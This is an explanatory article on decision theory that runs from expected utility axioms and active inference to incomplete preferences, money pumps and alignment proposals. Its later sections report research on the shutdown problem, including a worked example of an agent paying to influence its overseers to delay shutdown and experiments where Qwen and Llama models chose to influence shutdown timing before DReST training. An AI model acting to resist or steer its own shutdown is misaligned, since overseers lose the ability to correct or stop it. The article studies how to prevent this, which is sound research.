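# Models of intelligence without a single objective: conflicting goals, unquantified uncertainty and random choice

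## Intelligence as optimisation, and which assumptions are disputed

Decision theory is the study of how an agent's choices depend, or ought to depend, on its beliefs and desires. An agent is anything that perceives its surroundings and acts on them, including people, firms, robots and even thermostats. Most formal work on agents, in economics, statistics and artificial intelligence (AI), is based on the assumption that an intelligent agent has a single measure of how good each outcome is, assigns a probability to everything that might happen, and takes the action that scores best on average. A system that does this is called an optimising agent.

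A smaller and more scattered body of work drops at least one of the assumptions behind intelligence as optimisation. In these models, the agent may have unranked goals, use many probability distributions or none, choose at random, or consist of conflicting parts. A model is pluralist if several goals, hypotheses or decision processes stay active in one agent and never reduce to one.

Russell, in *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, traces the idea of intelligence as optimisation to Aristotle, who wrote that people deliberate about means and take the end as given. In 1662 Antoine Arnauld added probability, advising people to maximise the expected value of the outcome, and in 1738 Daniel Bernoulli replaced money with an inner quantity, utility. Naudé (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Economics of Decision-Making*, retells the puzzle behind Bernoulli's step. A casino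 tosses a coin until it lands heads and pays 2ⁿ dollars if that happens on toss n. Each possible length of the game adds one dollar to the expected payout, so the total is infinite, yet nobody would pay much to play. If utility grows as the logarithm of money, the game is worth only 4 dollars to someone with no other wealth.

When AI emerged as a field in the 1940s and 1950s, some researchers wanted to imitate human thinking. According to Russell, the field settled instead on rationality, the idea that a machine is more intelligent the better its actions can be expected to serve its goals. He calls this the standard model and points out that many other fields use it too. Control theorists minimise cost functions, statisticians minimise expected loss, and economists maximise utility, welfare or profit.

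### Expected utility and its axioms

The modern form dates from 1944, when John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern derived it from four axioms about an agent's preferences among lotteries, which are options that lead to various outcomes with known probabilities. Completeness means that, given any two lotteries, the agent either prefers one or finds them equally good. Transitivity means that if the agent likes B at least as much as A, and C at least as much as B, then it likes C at least as much as A. Continuity means that if B ranks between A and C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B. Independence means that if the agent prefers one option to another, it still does when each is mixed, at the same odds, with a third.

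An agent satisfies all four axioms if and only if there is a function u, giving each outcome a number, such that the agent always ranks lotteries by their expected utility:

EU(L) = Σₖ pₖ · u(oₖ)

Here pₖ is the probability that lottery L yields outcome oₖ. Expected utility maximisation means choosing the lottery for which this sum is largest.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) uses a choice of holidays to show how utilities are assigned. A traveller likes Cardiff best, then Bangkok, then Amsterdam. Cardiff is given a utility of 1 and Amsterdam 0. She is then asked what chance of Cardiff, with Amsterdam as the alternative, would make a gamble exactly as attractive as a sure trip to Bangkok. She answers three quarters, so u(Bangkok) = 0.75. If she is then offered either Bangkok for certain or a draw with an 80 per cent chance of Cardiff and a 20 per cent chance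 of Amsterdam, she takes the draw, because its expected utility is 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.8. She would make the same choice on a scale from 1 for Amsterdam to 5 for Cardiff, where Bangkok would get 4 and the draw 4.2, because only the relative sizes of the gaps between utilities matter.

The traveller does not have to calculate anything, because the utility function summarises preferences she already has. Economists therefore say that an agent behaves *as if* it were maximising expected utility.

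Lotteries come with their probabilities attached, and most real choices don't. A mountaineer deciding whether to try for a summit may have weather statistics for the region, but she still has to judge how well they apply to this mountain on this day. In 1954 Leonard Savage extended the theory to such cases. His options are acts, each of which assigns an outcome to every possible state of the world: a walk without an umbrella is very pleasant if the sky stays dry and miserable if it rains. Savage proved that an agent whose preferences over acts obey a longer list of axioms has a utility function and also exactly one probability function P, and that it ranks each act f by

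U(f) = Σₛ u(f(s)) · P(s)

If a dry walk without an umbrella is worth 1, a wet one 0, and any walk with an umbrella 0.8, the agent carries the umbrella whenever it thinks rain more than 20 per cent likely. Preferences can also reveal probabilities. For example, someone who would rather bet on heads than on tails for the same prize evidently thinks heads more likely.

Real people break these axioms. The best-known violations of independence come from the French economist Maurice Allais, who described them in 1953. Imagine a hundred numbered tickets, one of which wins. In one choice, option A pays 2,400 dollars whichever ticket comes up, while option B pays nothing on ticket 1, 2,500 dollars on tickets 2 to 34 and 2,400 dollars on the rest. Many people take the certain 2,400. In another choice, option C pays 2,400 dollars on tickets 1 to 34, option D pays 2,500 dollars on tickets 2 to 34, and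 every other ticket pays nothing. Now many people go for the 2,500. No utility function fits both answers. Preferring A to B implies, once the 66 tickets with equal prizes drop out, that

0.34 · u(2400) > 0.33 · u(2500) + 0.01 · u(0)

and preferring D to C implies the same inequality the other way round.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, people do this "without seeming irrational". They can explain that a small risk of going home with nothing matters more to them when they could have a sure gain instead. So when decision theorists call an agent non-rational or incoherent, they usually mean that its preferences violate one of the axioms, not that it is foolish. Intuitions that conflict with an axiom can also mislead. Many people say they would refuse any gamble between losing their life and gaining 10 dollars, whatever the odds, which would violate continuity. Yet the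 same people will accept the small risk of death in crossing a road to pick up a 10-dollar note.

### One reward, summed over time

Reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns from a numerical reward by trial and error, has the same form stretched over many steps. Its usual setting is a Markov decision process. At each step the agent is in some state s, takes an action a, and receives a reward R(s, a), which is a single number. It then moves to a new state with a probability that depends only on s and a. A rule for choosing actions is a policy, written π, and the agent seeks the policy with the largest expected discounted sum of rewards:

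J(π) = E_π[ Σₜ γᵗ · R(sₜ, aₜ) ]

The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 12 that arrives two steps from now is worth 12 × 0.81 = 9.72, so the agent prefers an immediate reward of 10.

This theory is narrower than von Neumann and Morgenstern's. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) points out that the value of a whole history must be a sum of rewards for single moments, which makes a wish like keeping a promise hard to express. Whether delivering a parcel on Friday keeps a promise depends on what somebody said on Monday, so the designer must include that in the description of Friday's state. A utility function over whole histories can capture promises, but it still gives every history one number, as a sum of rewards does, so it cannot represent outcomes that the agent is unable to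 compare.

AIXI, a theoretical agent that Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000, is the limiting case of intelligence as optimisation. It considers every computable environment, gives simpler ones more weight, and takes the action with the highest expected total reward under that single weighted mixture. Hutter dropped the Markov assumption, so the future may depend on the entire past. No real computer could run the full calculation. Naudé quotes Hutter's conclusion that every task that takes intelligence can naturally be formulated as maximising some expected utility.

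### Active inference: goals as stubborn beliefs

Expected utility theorists keep beliefs and goals apart, with probabilities for one and utilities for the other. Active inference, a theory that grew out of the neuroscientist Karl Friston's work on the brain, merges the two, and it still has a single objective. The agent carries a model p(y, x), a joint probability for its observations y and for the hidden states x of the world that cause them. It also has a current belief q(x) about those states. Perception and action both serve to lower one quantity, the variational free energy:

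F[q] = E_q[ log q(x) − log p(y, x) ]

where E_q is an average weighted by the belief q. De Vries (2026), in *Active Inference for Physical AI Agents*, rewrites it in a form that is easier to read:

F[q] = −log p(y) + D( q(x) ‖ p(x | y) )

The term −log p(y) is the surprise, which is large when the agent's model makes the observation improbable. D, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the belief q is from the one Bayes' rule would give. Since D is never negative, free energy is an upper limit on surprise. *Generalised Bellman recurrence and three dualities in sequential decision-making* (2026) adds that the two are equal exactly when q is the Bayesian belief.

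A medical example from de Vries's paper illustrates this. A disease affects 1 person in 100, and a test detects 95 per cent of cases but also flags 15 per cent of healthy people. By Bayes' rule, a patient who tests positive has only about a 6 per cent chance of being ill. A positive result has probability 0.158, so its surprise, the negative natural logarithm of that probability, is about 1.85. A doctor who believes the 6 per cent figure has a free energy of about 1.85. A doctor who mistakes the test's 95 per cent detection rate for the patient's chance of illness has a free energy of about 4.32, and could lower it just by reasoning better.

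An agent can lower its free energy through action as well as perception, because action changes what it will observe next. Someone who expects to be warm and feels cold can give up the expectation or put on a coat. In active inference, a goal is an expectation so hard to revise that changing the world is easier. *Active inference and artificial reasoning* (2025) treats preferred outcomes as prior beliefs, and equates minimising free energy with maximising the evidence for the agent's own model.

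Planning needs a further step because the observations haven't happened yet. De Vries, Nuijten and colleagues (2025), in *Expected Free Energy-based Planning as Variational Inference*, write the agent's preferences as a probability distribution over future states, high where the agent wants to end up, and score each plan by its expected free energy. A plan scores badly if it is likely to lead far from the preferred states, or if the observations along the way would leave the agent unsure where it is. It scores well if the agent would learn something about how its world works. The agent therefore seeks information without a separate bonus for curiosity. Removing the preferences from the score leaves Bayesian experimental design, the choice of experiments purely for the information they provide.

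Active inference is closely linked to expected utility theory. In a variant that de Vries and colleagues also give, the preferences are a distribution p̂(y) over observations. Without the information-seeking terms, a plan's score is the average of −log p̂(y), so an agent that minimises it acts exactly like an expected utility maximiser with utility function log p̂(y). If p̂ gives a warm evening probability 0.8 and a cold one 0.1, the warm evening's utility is higher by log 8, or about 2.08 units. *Active Inference as a Model of Agency* (2024) makes the broader claim that active inference includes both expected utility theory and Bayesian experimental design.

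How well this describes real organisms is a separate question. According to De Vries, treating a system's internal states as beliefs about the world is an interpretation that the underlying physics does not require. His paper argues on theoretical grounds for building robots this way and reports no benchmark comparisons with other methods. In both active inference and expected utility theory, an agent has one quantity to improve, although the theories differ on whether a goal is a kind of belief.

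### The assumptions in dispute

Critics attack this shared picture in different places: the single ranking of outcomes, the single probability distribution, and the single best action.

The single ranking depends on completeness, the assumption that an agent can compare any two options. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy asks whether an agent should be able to compare two more people learning to read with two more people living to sixty. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues describe someone choosing between a democratic country where they risk severe poverty and a materially secure one without political freedom. Such a person may have incomplete preferences: for some pairs of options, they neither prefer one nor consider the two equally good. Whether completeness holds depends largely on what "preference" means. If it means whatever a person chooses, as in the economists' theory of revealed preference,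 completeness holds automatically, because a person facing two options will end up doing something. If it means a judgement that one option is better, a person may have no such judgement, and many philosophers hold that rationality does not require them to form one. Most decision theorists require only that the gaps could be filled without violating the other axioms.

Savage's theorem gives an agent a single probability distribution, and active inference also uses one, in the agent's single model of the world. But the mountaineer may have no grounds for putting the chance of a storm at 30 per cent rather than 40. Some theorists would then represent her uncertainty with a set of probability distributions, called a credal set. Others doubt that numbers help at all under Knightian uncertainty, which no single probability can capture and which includes possibilities nobody has thought of. Naudé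 reports that economists and AI researchers mostly fall back on Bayes' theorem here, although it remains contentious where an agent's starting probabilities should come from.

An expected utility maximiser with no opponents never has a positive reason to choose at random, because the expected utility of a random mixture is an average of its parts and cannot exceed the best of them. Our traveller valued the draw at 0.8 and Bangkok at 0.75, so tossing a coin between them would give her an expected utility of 0.775, which is worse than taking the draw. Randomising can help in games against opponents, as Pierre Rémond de Montmort noticed in 1713, because they can second-guess a predictable player. But a player who randomises for that reason still has one utility function. Active inference agents may also draw their actions at random, from probabilities already fixed by minimising free energy.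 More radical proposals start from non-deterministic choice, in which the theory fixes only the probabilities of actions, or only a set of permitted actions, with no single objective behind them. These proposals do not imply anything about whether physics is deterministic.

A model can drop one of these assumptions and keep the others. Some proposals drop several at once. One example is coalitional agency, in which the agent consists of subagents that compete, bargain and vote.

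### Does, should, and should be built to

"Intelligence is optimisation" can mean that minds optimise, that a rational agent should optimise, or that engineers should build AI systems that optimise. People often confuse these claims, though the evidence for each is different.

Machine-learning researchers often use a weaker version of the claim to describe people. In this version, called Boltzmann rationality, the probability of a choice c is proportional to exp(β · E[U(c)]), so better options are more likely but not certain to be chosen. When β is zero, all options are equally likely; as β grows, the person approaches a perfect optimiser. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues object that people depart from the optimum in systematic ways, whereas the formula treats these departures as random noise. People respond to how a question is framed, weigh losses more heavily than gains, and misjudge very high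 and very low probabilities. Defenders can answer that much of this behaviour is a sensible use of limited brainpower, since habits, for example, save the effort of planning. This is a strong answer, and Zhi-Xuan and colleagues themselves recommend this approach for modelling people. But the defence risks being trivial, because almost any behaviour, even that of an "agent" that does nothing, can be described as maximising something.

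Evidence that real agents violate the axioms does not refute the claim that a rational agent ought to obey them. The main support for that claim is the money pump, a series of trades that are each acceptable to the agent but together leave it certainly worse off. It is disputed whether agents with incomplete preferences are vulnerable to money pumps. Even a successful argument would not show that real systems obey the axioms, because for a large class of utility functions no agent can tractably compute choices that obey them.

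The engineering claim can fail even if the others hold. Russell thinks optimisation is a reasonable standard for people, who are entitled to pursue their own objectives, but a bad design for machines, because designers can seldom specify an objective completely and correctly. His example is software that selects social media posts to maximise clicks, which can learn to make its users more predictable. He proposes a machine that is uncertain what people want and learns it from their behaviour. This machine still optimises, because its only objective is to satisfy human preferences as far as possible. Russell notes that if no further evidence about the objective could ever arrive, the uncertainty would average out to one definite objective.

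Zhi-Xuan and colleagues go further and propose giving AI tools preferences that are complete only within a task. A system that ranks outcomes across all its tasks has an incentive to steer its user towards requests that are easier to satisfy. Removing the ranking between tasks removes that incentive, though they concede that nobody yet knows how to engineer this at scale. Naudé thinks expected utility theory may fit machines better than it fits people, but he confines it to the "small worlds" of narrow applications.

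Many of these arguments rely on the prediction that sufficiently advanced AI systems will become expected utility maximisers whatever their designers intend. That prediction needs its own evidence. The philosopher Elliott Thornley, for instance, has argued about whether advanced AI systems will satisfy the axioms without taking a position on whether rationality requires them.

### Many goals in one agent, or many kinds of intelligence

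"Pluralism" has another meaning in this field. Oldenburg, Dhar and Søgaard (2025), in *Realist and Pluralist Conceptions of Intelligence and Their Implications on AI Research*, contrast intelligence realists, for whom intelligence is one universal capacity measurable in any system, with intelligence pluralists, for whom it is a collection of capacities tied to particular bodies and surroundings, with no common scale. The realist view has a formula, from Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter:

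Υ(π) = Σ_μ w_μ · V_μ(π)

V_μ(π) is how well agent π does in environment μ, w_μ is the weight of that environment, and the sum gives any agent a single score. Pluralists reply with cases like the desert ant, which finds its way home over featureless ground by keeping track of the distances and directions it has walked. The same method would do badly in a forest, where there are many obstacles and landmarks. Oldenburg and colleagues admit that pluralism has a drawback, because if every adaptation that works counts as intelligent, the word no longer distinguishes anything.

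Their dispute is about comparing different systems, whereas a pluralist model, in the sense used here, describes what happens inside one system. A person could take either side on each question independently. An ant might be a plain optimiser whose only goal is to get back to the nest, even if no scale could rank it against a human navigator. A realist might find that, for a given amount of computing power, the machine with the highest score on Legg and Hutter's measure was a set of modules in constant conflict.

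The octopus does not fit neatly into either of the two debates. Much of its neural processing happens in its arms, which work semi-autonomously. Oldenburg and colleagues use it to illustrate the view that intelligence does not reduce to one central algorithm. A realist can answer that computation spread over eight arms may still serve one optimisation. A pluralist model of the octopus would need a further claim that anatomy alone cannot settle, for example that the arms sometimes pursue different ends and that nothing in the animal reduces those ends to one.

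## Choosing between goals that cannot be ranked

Someone who prefers neither of two options may not find them equally good. Her preferences are then incomplete, which the small-improvement test can reveal. Suppose a woman has two job offers, one as a schoolteacher and one as a boatbuilder, and after long thought she prefers neither. If she found them equally good, any improvement to one, however small, should make her prefer it. But if the school adds £1 a year to the salary, she will probably still be undecided, even though she would choose the teaching job with the extra pound over the same job without it. If she is still undecided, she did not find the two original offers equally good.

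The reasoning relies on transitivity. Call the teaching job A, the same job with the extra pound A+, and boatbuilding B. If A and B were equally good, then A+, being better than A, would also be better than B. She doesn't prefer A+ to B, so A and B were not equally good. Decision theorists call this a preferential gap. *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice* (Thornley, Roman and colleagues, 2024) applies the same test to the behaviour of AI agents. An indifferent agent reacts to every improvement, or "sweetening", of either option, while an agent with a preferential gap ignores some sweetenings, though not necessarily all. For example, another £50,000 a year might well persuade the woman to teach.

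Some philosophers dispute this conclusion. One career may be better for her, by more than a pound's worth, and she may not know which. Or "better" may be a vague word, like "bald", with no sharp boundary. The test cannot rule out either explanation. Ignorance is least plausible as an explanation when more information would not help, for instance if she has spent several years in each job and still cannot say which is better.

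### A set of utility functions

Robert Aumann studied what happens to expected utility theory without completeness in 1962. Juan Dubra, Fabio Maccheroni and Efe Ok proved in 2004 that a set U of utility functions represents the preferences of an agent that satisfies the other axioms. The agent likes lottery L at least as much as lottery M if and only if

EU_u(L) ≥ EU_u(M) for every u in U

The agent prefers L to M if every function gives L at least as high a value as M and at least one gives L a higher value. If some functions give L the higher value and others give it to M, the agent neither prefers one option nor is indifferent between them.

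In the example, the function u₁ might reflect how much the woman values security, and u₂ how much she values craft. Suppose teaching scores 6 on u₁ and 3 on u₂, while boatbuilding scores 4 and 5. The extra pound adds perhaps 0.001 to both of teaching's scores. Teaching still scores higher than boatbuilding on u₁ and lower on u₂, so the two careers cannot be ranked.

Averaging the two functions gives her a ranking that she doesn't have. With equal weights, both careers score 4.5, so the extra pound decides her career, which she denied it could do. Other weights make one career better even without the extra pound.

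### Levi on acting before a conflict is resolved

In *Hard Choices* (1986), the philosopher Isaac Levi asked how a person should decide when their values conflict and they have no grounds yet for settling the conflict. Suppose a woman must tell a school by Friday whether she will take a teaching job, but she hasn't worked out how much security matters to her. Levi held that she can choose rationally without first resolving the conflict, and that choosing does not resolve it. If she accepts the job, that does not mean she judged it better. This contradicts the theory of revealed preference, which equates her preference with her choice.

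It remains to say which options she may choose. Suppose she has three offers, with these scores:

| Option | Security (u₁) | Craft (u₂) | Average with equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0 | 5 |
| B | 0 | 10 | 5 |
| C | 4 | 4 | 4 |

A permissive rule, which the economist Amartya Sen favoured, allows any option that no rival beats. All three options pass. A is better than C for security but worse for craft, and B is better than C for craft but worse for security, so neither is better than C under every function.

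Levi's stricter rule allows an option only if it is best under at least one permissible function. Levi counted every weighted average of u₁ and u₂ as permissible, because each is a possible way of resolving the conflict. If security has weight w, A scores 10w, B scores 10(1 − w), and C scores 4. The better of A and B always scores at least 5, so C is never best and Levi rejects it. He would allow a better compromise. If C scored 6 on both functions, it would be best at equal weights, even though it came second on both security and craft.

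Often several options pass, as A and B do here. Levi then let the agent choose among them by a further standard, such as avoiding the worst possible outcome, but did not take this to resolve the original conflict. He applied the same approach to uncertainty represented by sets of probabilities.

A fair coin toss between A and B has an expected score of 5 on both functions. An agent represented by these functions therefore prefers the toss to C, even though it prefers neither A nor B to C.

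### The money pump

The best-known objection to incomplete preferences is that they can expose someone to a money pump. Suppose the woman with the teaching job holds A+, the offer with the extra pound, and a trader proposes that she swap it for B, the boatbuilding job. She doesn't prefer A+ to B, so the swap is acceptable. The trader then proposes that she swap B for A, the teaching job without the extra pound. She doesn't prefer B to A, so this swap is acceptable too. She now holds A, which she likes less than A+. If B is also incomparable with still lower teaching salaries, the trader can repeat the swaps and take another pound each time.

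This money pump is weaker than the one against cyclic preferences. Someone who prefers X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X has a positive reason to make every trade in the circle, and may even pay for each one. The woman's preferences allow her to make both swaps and take a sure loss, but they give her no positive reason to make either swap. Johan Gustafsson holds in *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022) that allowing a sure loss is enough to make her preferences irrational.

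*Will AI Avoid Exploitation?* (Bales, 2023) examines how such arguments support predictions about AI. On this reasoning, an agent that breaks any of the four axioms of expected utility theory is open to a money pump, which means a trader can drain it of resources. Developers will work hard to make advanced AI systems competent, and a system that can be drained in this way is not very competent. The conclusion is that advanced systems will obey the axioms and behave as if they were maximising expected utility.

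Bales finds that the argument fails for continuity, because nobody has found a money pump against agents that violate it. Suppose an agent prefers A to B and B to C, but always takes B rather than accept even the smallest risk of C for a chance of A. It will pay a penny to escape a risk of C, whether that risk is 10, 1 or 0.1 per cent. Each penny removes a risk of C, and the agent never suffers a guaranteed loss, though its choices may look foolish. On completeness, Bales suspects that the money pump succeeds when the aim is to model how advanced AI will behave. He says so in a footnote and does not argue the point in full, so his suspicion should not carry much weight.

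### Refusing anything worse than an option already turned down

Elliott Thornley replied in his essay *There are no coherence theorems* (2023) that the agent can follow a rule of never choosing an option worse than one it has already turned down. The woman who gives up A+ for B must then refuse A, because A is worse than A+. The rule never makes her act against a preference, since she had none between B and A. It also ensures that she never ends up with an option worse than one she gave up. Sami Petersen, in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (2023), developed a formal rule for sequences of choices and proved that agents who follow it avoid sure losses.

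Critics object that the rule makes past choices matter. If two people with identical preferences both hold B and are offered A, the one who gave up A+ to get B must refuse, while the one who has always held B may accept. Gustafsson considers this irrational because what it is rational to do should depend only on what the agent can still reach. The objection has some force, since decision theorists usually tell people to ignore sunk costs. But people who keep resolutions also let the past guide them, and few would call that irrational. The dispute may not matter much for predicting AI systems. If training penalises sure losses, a system could learn to refuse such trades whether or not refusing is rational, though it would need some record of what it had turned down.

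Another worry is that the rule completes the agent's preferences over time. After giving up A+, the woman consistently refuses to trade B for A, so an observer would conclude that she prefers B. After enough such refusals, she might be indistinguishable from someone with a complete ranking. The rule does narrow her choices, but she can still trade A+ for B, and B for A+, as often as she likes, because neither is worse than the other. The rule therefore never makes her act as if she ranked one above the other. Petersen argued that following his rule does not in general amount to completing one's preferences.

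### A contract that completes the preferences

*Why Not Subagents?* (2023), by John Wentworth and David Lorell, argues instead that an agent with incomplete preferences would miss a gain, and so would have a reason to complete them. It does not claim that the agent would suffer a loss.

They treat an agent with incomplete preferences as a group of subagents, each with its own utility function and a veto over any trade that makes it worse off. Suppose half of the trades on offer add 10 to u₁ and take 1 from u₂, while the other half take 1 from u₁ and add 10 to u₂. One subagent or the other vetoes every trade, so both gain nothing. If they signed a contract in advance to accept all the trades, each would expect to gain

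½ × 10 + ½ × (−1) = 4.5 per trade

From then on the agent would act as if it were maximising u₁ + u₂. More generally, when an agent can mix its policies at random, any policy that cannot be improved for one subagent without harming another maximises some weighted sum of their utilities.

This is a better argument than the money pump, because signing raises the expected value of both functions, but it does not show that incomplete preferences disappear. The agent needs to know roughly which trades are coming, because if the second kind never arrives, the contract lowers u₂ with no gain in return. It also has to choose between contracts. Under another contract, it would accept every trade of the first kind but only half of the second kind, for an expected gain of 4.75 in u₁ and 2 in u₂. This contract is better according to u₁ and the original is better according to u₂, so the agent is again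 choosing between goals that it cannot rank.

An agent might also reject the rule that it should prefer a gamble whenever the gamble has higher expected utility under all its utility functions. Thornley and his co-authors expect advanced agents to satisfy a condition called Negative Dominance, which they take from the philosopher Harvey Lederman. Under this condition, an agent that prefers lottery X to lottery Y must prefer some possible outcome of X to some possible outcome of Y. Such an agent doesn't prefer the coin toss between A and B to option C in the table above. It also doesn't prefer the contract to the vetoes for a single trade, because it prefers neither possible result of the contract to no trade. It therefore gives up gambles that have higher expected utility under both of its utility functions, which many people would consider a mistake.

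So agents with incomplete preferences can avoid sure losses, but to do so they have to let their past choices constrain their later ones. It is less certain that they would keep their preferences incomplete when they could gain by completing them, and this depends on how they treat gambles.

### Beyond preferences in alignment

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues reject the main assumptions of what they call the preferentist approach to alignment, the usual approach of finding out what people prefer and then building a system that satisfies those preferences. One of these assumptions is that a rational agent must maximise expected utility. They argue that expected utility theory is not necessary for rational agency, because agents can avoid exploitation without a complete ranking of their options, for which they cite Thornley, Petersen and Bales. They argue that it is not sufficient either, because it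 takes preferences as given, so an agent that consistently maximised suffering would satisfy every axiom. The theory also does not explain how reasons change what someone prefers, as when a person stops eating meat after visiting a slaughterhouse.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues therefore propose that where human values resist comparison, an AI system could represent them with several utilities, or with a range of values for each option. They argue that a single reward function suits only narrow tasks, in which people are willing to trade their values off against one another. A general-purpose assistant should instead meet the standards of its role, as a good doctor or lawyer does, and the people it affects should negotiate those standards. This would not remove hard choices, because negotiators disagree too, but it would stop designers from settling them by picking the weights in a formula. Zhi-Xuan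 and colleagues call their arguments relatively brief and do not claim to prove any single thesis. Their case on money pumps is only as strong as the replies described above.

In *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) use game theory to reach a related conclusion. They study an assistance game, a formal version of Russell's proposal, in which a robot must learn what a human wants. The robot first learns from some preferences the human reveals. It can then act at once, do nothing, or defer to the human, who may let it proceed or switch it off. Benavoli and colleagues prove that the robot will always stay under human supervision if the human is fully rational. If the human makes mistakes, the robot must at least model its own uncertainty about what the human wants, or it may stop deferring.

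To train a language model, companies commonly show people two answers and ask which is better, with no option to say that the two are incomparable. Someone with incomplete preferences, who cannot compare the answers, has to pick anyway and may pick differently next week. Benavoli and colleagues prove that such a person looks less than fully rational to the robot, so the guarantee of supervision no longer applies. To restore it, the robot must allow for incomplete preferences. The result shows what the robot needs if it is to treat a rational but undecided human as rational. It does not show that every safe assistant must allow for incomplete preferences, so it is narrower than the paper's title suggests.

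Their treatment of shutdown departs from expected utility theory in a different way. They give an instruction to shut down strict priority over every other task, so no amount of success elsewhere can outweigh disobeying it. Such a ranking can be complete, but it violates continuity, the axiom for which Bales found no money pump.

### Training agents to have no preference about shutdown

Thornley has proposed giving agents incomplete preferences so that they accept shutdown. The shutdown problem is to design an agent that shuts down when people press a button, doesn't try to cause or prevent the pressing, and otherwise does its job well. In 2024 he proved that, under fairly ordinary assumptions, including that the agent has complete preferences, an agent will try to prevent the pressing if it prefers what it expects to get when the button stays unpressed. If it has the opposite preference,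 it will try to get the button pressed.

A trajectory is the whole course of an agent's operation up to shutdown. Thornley proposes that an agent should have preferences between trajectories of the same length, so that it tries to do well, but none between trajectories of different lengths. This is called Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories, or POST. Such an agent must have incomplete preferences by the small-improvement test, because it prefers a long run with two coins to a long run with one, yet has no preference between either of them and a short run with one coin.

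Thornley and colleagues define preference by behaviour. An agent prefers X to Y if it would always choose X, and lacks a preference if it would choose between them at random. This makes the idea testable, but random choice is an imperfect sign of a missing preference. An indifferent agent may also choose at random. Someone who picks the better option 95 per cent of the time, and the worse one by mistake otherwise, has a preference in the everyday sense but not under this definition. In an experiment by Marina Agranov and Pietro Ortoleva (2017), most people gave varying answers to the same question asked several times in a row, even though they knew it was being repeated. Incomplete preferences could explain that, but so could a liking for variety. Repeating the choice with one option slightly improved helps to distinguish a preferential gap from indifference.

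The first experiments used gridworlds, small grids of squares that an agent moves around. In the main gridworld, the run ends after four steps unless the agent presses a button that adds four more. The best coin it can reach in a short run is worth 2, and the best in a long run is worth 3. An agent with an ordinary reward learns to press the button and collect the coin worth 3.

To train a different habit, Thornley and colleagues had the agent repeat the same gridworld many times and made the reward depend on its earlier runs. In run i, the reward for collecting a coin of value c is

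λ^(N − (i − 1)/k) · c/m

Here λ is a number between 0 and 1, N is how often the agent has already chosen a run of this length, k is the number of possible lengths, and m is the most the agent could collect in a run of this length. Dividing by m means the best coin gives the same basic reward in a short run as in a long one. The other factor penalises repetition. With λ = 0.9 and two lengths, after ten long runs in a row, the agent's next reward is multiplied by 0.9⁵ ≈ 0.59 if it chooses another long run, but by 0.9⁻⁵ ≈ 1.69 if it chooses a short one.

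The agent cannot tell which run it is in, so it cannot deliberately alternate between lengths. Thornley and colleagues prove that every best policy chooses each length with equal probability and then collects as much as possible in the time available. Their reward function is called Discounted Reward for Same-Length Trajectories (DReST). Training with DReST still maximises a single number, although it produces an agent without a complete ranking.

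They measure success in two ways. With C the value of the coins collected and l the length of the run:

Usefulness = Σ_l P(l) · E[C | l] / max E[C | l]

Neutrality = −Σ_l P(l) · log₂ P(l)

Usefulness is the share of the available coins that the agent collects, given the length it chose. Neutrality is highest when the agent chooses every length equally often, and its maximum with two lengths is 1.

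After 131,072 runs, DReST agents scored 0.99 for neutrality, against 0.20 for agents with the ordinary reward. They were slightly less useful, scoring 0.90 against 0.94. The method also tolerated errors in m, with neutrality still above 0.5 when one length offered up to ten times as much reward as the other. But Thornley and colleagues trained a separate agent for each gridworld. They found the pattern of the small-improvement test by combining different agents' choices, so no single agent had shown it.

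In *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026) used two standard reinforcement learning algorithms, PPO and A2C, to train neural networks on many gridworlds, then tested the networks on new ones. A later write-up, also titled *Towards shutdownable agents*, replaced an early language-model test with a larger one on two fairly small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B. In each question, the model chose among a good short run, a bad short run, a good long run and a bad long run. The models trained on 2,048 questions and were tested on 500 from task families they had not seen.

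| Agent | Usefulness before DReST, or with ordinary reward | Usefulness with DReST | Neutrality before DReST, or with ordinary reward | Neutrality with DReST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple agent, same gridworld | 0.94 | 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.99 |
| PPO, new gridworlds | 0.67 | 0.74 | 0.00 | 0.75 |
| A2C, new gridworlds | 0.64 | 0.74 | 0.00 | 0.77 |
| Qwen3-8B, new questions | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.01 | 1.00 |
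| Llama-3.1-8B, new questions | 0.94 | 1.00 | 0.71 | 1.00 |

The neural networks trained with DReST were less useful than those trained with the ordinary reward on the training gridworlds, but more useful on new ones. Cullen and colleagues had not expected this. They suggest that choosing at random kept the networks from fitting the training examples too closely.

### From random choice to accepting shutdown

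Thornley argues that an agent that chooses at random between long and short runs won't necessarily resist shutdown half the time, because deployed agents seldom choose a length outright. They choose between lotteries over lengths, and shifting the odds usually uses resources. Suppose an agent will collect 4 coins if people shut it down early and 10 if they shut it down late, and each is equally likely. It could spend one coin on influencing its overseers, which would cut the chance of early shutdown to 10 per cent. The expected number of coins would rise from 7 to 0.1 × 3 + 0.9 × 9 = 8.4, so an ordinary maximiser would spend the coin. But the agent would have one coin fewer whether shutdown came early or late. If it has no preference about when shutdown happens, the better odds of a late shutdown don't compensate for the lost coin, so it won't spend it.

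Besides POST, this step requires that the agent be unwilling to give anything up to shift probability between outcomes when it has no preference between them. Thornley and colleagues defend this condition by comparing an agent that breaks it to someone who freely decides to toss a coin and then pays to bias the coin, instead of just picking a side. They expect ordinary training to remove such waste, but they call their fuller argument somewhat speculative.

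Experiments on two language models, Qwen and Llama, offer some direct evidence. In 500 further questions, the models could influence when shutdown occurred by making a sacrifice like the one in the example. Neither model had trained on questions about lotteries. Before DReST training, Qwen chose to influence shutdown with an average probability of 0.62, and Llama with one of 0.42. After training, Qwen's average was 0.30 and Llama's was 0.23. The share of questions on which influencing shutdown was the most likely answer fell from 59 per cent to under 1 per cent for Qwen, and from 53 per cent to zero for Llama.

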